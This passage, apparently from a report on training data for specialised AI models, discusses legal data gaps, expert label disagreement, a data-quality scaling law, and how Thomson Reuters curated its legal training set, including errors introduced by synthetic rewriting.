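Developers can label legal documents by jurisdiction and give small jurisdictions a larger share of the training mixture. Adding more text without such labels could do harm. For example, a mostly American archive may make a model more fluent in law but also more likely to apply American law to a Swiss client's question.

Many disputes leave no judgment. Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, estimated that about two-thirds of civil cases in two American federal districts ended in settlement. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that parties tend to settle when the likely result is clear and go to trial when it isn't. If so, a model that learns from judgments would be trained mostly on close cases and might overestimate how uncertain an ordinary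 dispute is.

Courts do not publish every judgment either. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) used decisions collected from France's official database in July 2025. Only 86 of the 164 first-instance civil courts had published any, and no decision dated from before December 2023. This gap should shrink as more courts publish. Settlements will mostly remain in the files of law firms and insurers, which must keep them confidential. Invented cases like the ones Harvey used can fill part of the gap, but they reflect their writers' idea of a typical dispute.

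### When experts disagree

Experts supply the labels that developers use to train and test specialised models, and they often disagree. Floro and colleagues asked two legal experts whether passages from French court decisions applied particular articles of the Civil Code without citing them. The experts agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 cases. That sounds respectable, but they would have agreed on about half by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

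κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each expert gave the same number of "yes" answers but at random. One expert said yes to 50% of the cases and the other to 67%, so

p_e = 0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.50

and kappa is (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

For LEXam, three legal experts independently scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Two experts' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each difference by its square. The kappa averaged 0.49, which means the squared differences were about half as large as they would have been if each expert's scores had been shuffled among the answers.

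Fan and colleagues call the experts' weighted kappa of 0.49 "substantial agreement", although it is moderate on the most widely used scale. Kardos-Nyheim cites the same figure as evidence that excellent lawyers apply different standards. The correlation between the experts' scores was higher, at 0.70. If one expert is always harsher than another, weighted kappa falls but correlation doesn't, so some of the disagreement was probably about how strictly to mark, which is easier to fix than disagreement about the law.

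Averaging the scores does not solve the problem, because it produces a model that Kardos-Nyheim describes as "vaguely acceptable to everyone rather than correct according to anyone". Suppose one lawyer flags every risky clause in a contract, while another flags only those worth delaying the deal for. Either standard would be useful to a client. A model trained on both lawyers' labels learns to flag about half of the minor clauses, chosen almost arbitrarily, which meets neither standard.

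Floro and colleagues had a third expert settle the 339 disputed cases, and the expert nearly always chose "no". When they tested models on the final labels, two-thirds of the best system's false positives fell on disputed cases, which they take as a sign that models fail where experts disagree. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because 56% of all cases with a final "no" had been disputed, and random false positives would have fallen on disputed cases at the same rate.

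Chen and colleagues recommend recruiting experts from the same narrow speciality and having them independently label a small batch of difficult examples. The experts discuss their differences and improve the instructions before labelling the full set. Afterwards they revisit only the examples they still disagree on, and a neutral expert breaks any deadlock. Chen and colleagues say this works well in practice, but their guide gives no before-and-after figures.

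A tie-breaker gives the model one consistent standard but can hide a controversy. Kardos-Nyheim cites a survey which found that all traces of disagreement had been removed from legal datasets, and argues that a model should learn when a question is contested. That requires keeping each expert's answer alongside the final one.

### Conclusions without reasons

Finished documents leave out most of the thinking behind them. A contract contains the clause both sides accepted, but not the versions they rejected or why they stopped arguing. Authors skip what they expect readers to know, and lawyers have good reason not to record the weak points of their case.

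The information missing from specialised data is often what a professional most needs. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. It is important and heavily negotiated in most commercial contracts but almost never the main issue in a confidentiality agreement, and the wording of the clause doesn't show this difference. Court decisions explain more than contracts do, but they have gaps too. One French court wrote that growing rent arrears were not enough to prove bad faith. The passage doesn't mention the Civil Code's presumption of good faith, which a French lawyer would recognise.

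Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild missing reasoning by using hints in preference training. A model that could see the document gave the hints, each of which told the model in training to carry on, add the most important missing point, correct a mistake or stop. The resulting reasoning is a plausible way to reach the published conclusion, but it may not be how the author reached it. The method also can't recover arguments that the author rejected and left out of the document. To capture those, a company has to record its experts' decisions while they work.

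### A scaling law with a term for quality

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the quality of the data stays the same. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for it:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is the quality of the data, which ranges from just above 0 to 1 (perfectly clean), and γ measures how much quality matters. The other letters have the same meaning as before. When Q is 1, the formula is the same as Chinchilla's.

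They tested it by deliberately damaging clean text. In some of the samples, they replaced half the tokens, using random tokens for ordinary English web text and blanks for English-to-German translation. Q was the share of samples they left alone, from 1 down to 0.5. Seven quality levels, three dataset sizes and three repetitions made 63 training runs for each task.

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate damage, because γ came out well below 1. But the cost in data depends on the ratio of γ to β. By their formula, D tokens of quality Q are worth

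D × Q^(γ/β)

clean tokens.

| Task | β | γ | Value of the dataset with half its samples damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 0.396 | 0.401 | 50% of clean data |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 62% of clean data |

For web text, damaging half the samples raised loss as much as discarding half of them, even though half the tokens in each damaged sample were intact. Deleting bad documents should therefore do little harm if the developer can identify them. The increase in loss was larger for small datasets. With half the samples damaged, the fitted law gives an increase of 0.13 at 1 billion tokens and 0.05 at 10 billion.

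The experiments used one small model for each task, so they did not test whether larger models are less affected by bad data. They also used only random damage, while most defects in medical and legal archives are systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulate, and in the formula the penalty for poor quality shrinks towards zero as D grows, however low Q is. Systematic errors do not cancel out in this way, so more pneumonia records from the same hospitals would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion about asthma.

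Held-out loss may not reveal a systematic defect, because the test records usually share it. Copied notes even lower the loss, since copied text is easy to predict.

The same problem affects expert labels. According to the theory behind the law, if a fraction η of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, D labels are worth D × (1 − 2η)² correct ones. If the two French experts had each made random, independent mistakes at the same rate, an error rate of 21% would explain how often they disagreed, and their labels would be worth a third as many correct ones. But one expert said yes far more often than the other, so the differences were not random, and collecting more labels from the same two people would not average them out.

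Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that Q could also reflect poor coverage, repetition and synthetic text by adding up a penalty for each, but they did not test this. A hospital can't calculate Q for its archive unless it already knows which records are wrong.

### From 19 trillion tokens to 200 billion

The most detailed account of repairing a private archive describes how Thomson Reuters and DatologyAI cut their pool of public and private text down to Thomson's training set. The table lists the main steps and a problem each can leave behind.

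| Step | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | Removes identical documents | Documents that share long passages |
| Removal of test material | Removes text that shares a run of 13 tokens with a test | Paraphrased test questions |
| Quality filtering | Removes very short, repetitive or badly formatted documents, and picks out clear and informative ones | Well-written documents that are out of date |
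| Task matching | Gives more weight to documents that suit the model's future work | Rare topics |
| Synthetic rephrasing | Rewrites selected documents in new formats | Errors that the rewriting introduces |

The developers removed test material before selecting or rewriting anything, so no later step could bring it back. Exact deduplication would do little for hospital notes because each note is different, even though half the words are copied. None of these steps checks whether a ruling is still good law.

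While working out their method on public text, the developers identified the abilities their chosen benchmarks required, such as reading long documents or applying numerical rules, and added rewriting formats to train those abilities. This is sensible preparation for real work, but it can also raise scores by familiarising the model with the test format, as Ostapenko and colleagues found with medical exams.

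#### What happened to the other 98%?

The developers discarded more than 98% of the pool because they had fixed the size of the training set in advance to keep costs down, and they kept only the best material. Some of the discarded text was usable, and with twice the budget they could have kept more. The percentage also does not give the usable share of the company's own archive, because the pool included public text and about a third of the final set was synthetic.

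The final set contained about 67 billion tokens of company documents, or roughly 2% of a 3-trillion-token archive. The usable amount must lie between those two token counts. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of web text is usable, and the same share of this archive would be 0.3 to 1.2 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide, because edited legal text is probably cleaner than the web but also more repetitive. Buyers should be wary of an archive's raw token count until someone has removed the duplicates and tested a sample.

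#### Better data or better preparation?

Some of the gains that companies credit to private data could come from selecting and rewriting it. The best evidence is the trials of DatologyAI's curated replay data, which involved no private archive. Besides the gains in coding and on medical abstracts, the curated data raised scores on a reading test by 4.5 percentage points. Thomson's gain over Qwen in law was about five points. The models and tests were different, but careful preparation can evidently produce gains of that size.

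Chen and colleagues report that rephrasing specialised documents also brought clear benefits in their internal trials, which used public text as well. A competitor could apply both techniques to free court opinions, so comparing Thomson with a model trained on public legal text would be fair only if the developers curated both kinds of text equally well. Even then, curation might help private text more, because that text has more unfamiliar material to bring out.

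### Errors in rewritten text

Rephrasing can add mistakes to an archive valued mainly for its accuracy. A model that rewrites a ruling may drop an exception or turn "may" into "must", and the new version will read as well as the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data contain false statements and plan to reduce them in their next round of curation.

Experts helped choose the model that did the rewriting, but nobody could have checked all of its output. The synthetic third of the training set contains about 53 billion words. Reading it all would take the company's 1,500 attorney-editors about 300 working days, at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

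Automatic methods can also put a correct statement in the answer labelled as worse. If the software that built preference pairs from court opinions missed a connection between a rule and an issue, it could put a correct rule in the worse answer, and training would then teach the model to avoid that rule.

These errors are likely to be systematic, because a single model rewrites millions of documents in consistent ways. A second model can compare each new version with its source and reject any that add or omit a claim, though it may miss the same kinds of error that the first model makes. Simple software can check that names, numbers and citations match.

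Experts can also check a random sample, but this only puts an upper bound on the error rate. For their own dataset, Floro and colleagues had experts review 100 cases that a model had rejected. The experts found no mistakes, which showed with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 3%. Finding no mistakes in a random sample of 3,000 rewritten documents would lower that bound to 0.1%. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, Thomson's training set would contain about 67 million documents, and up to 67,000 of them could still be wrong.
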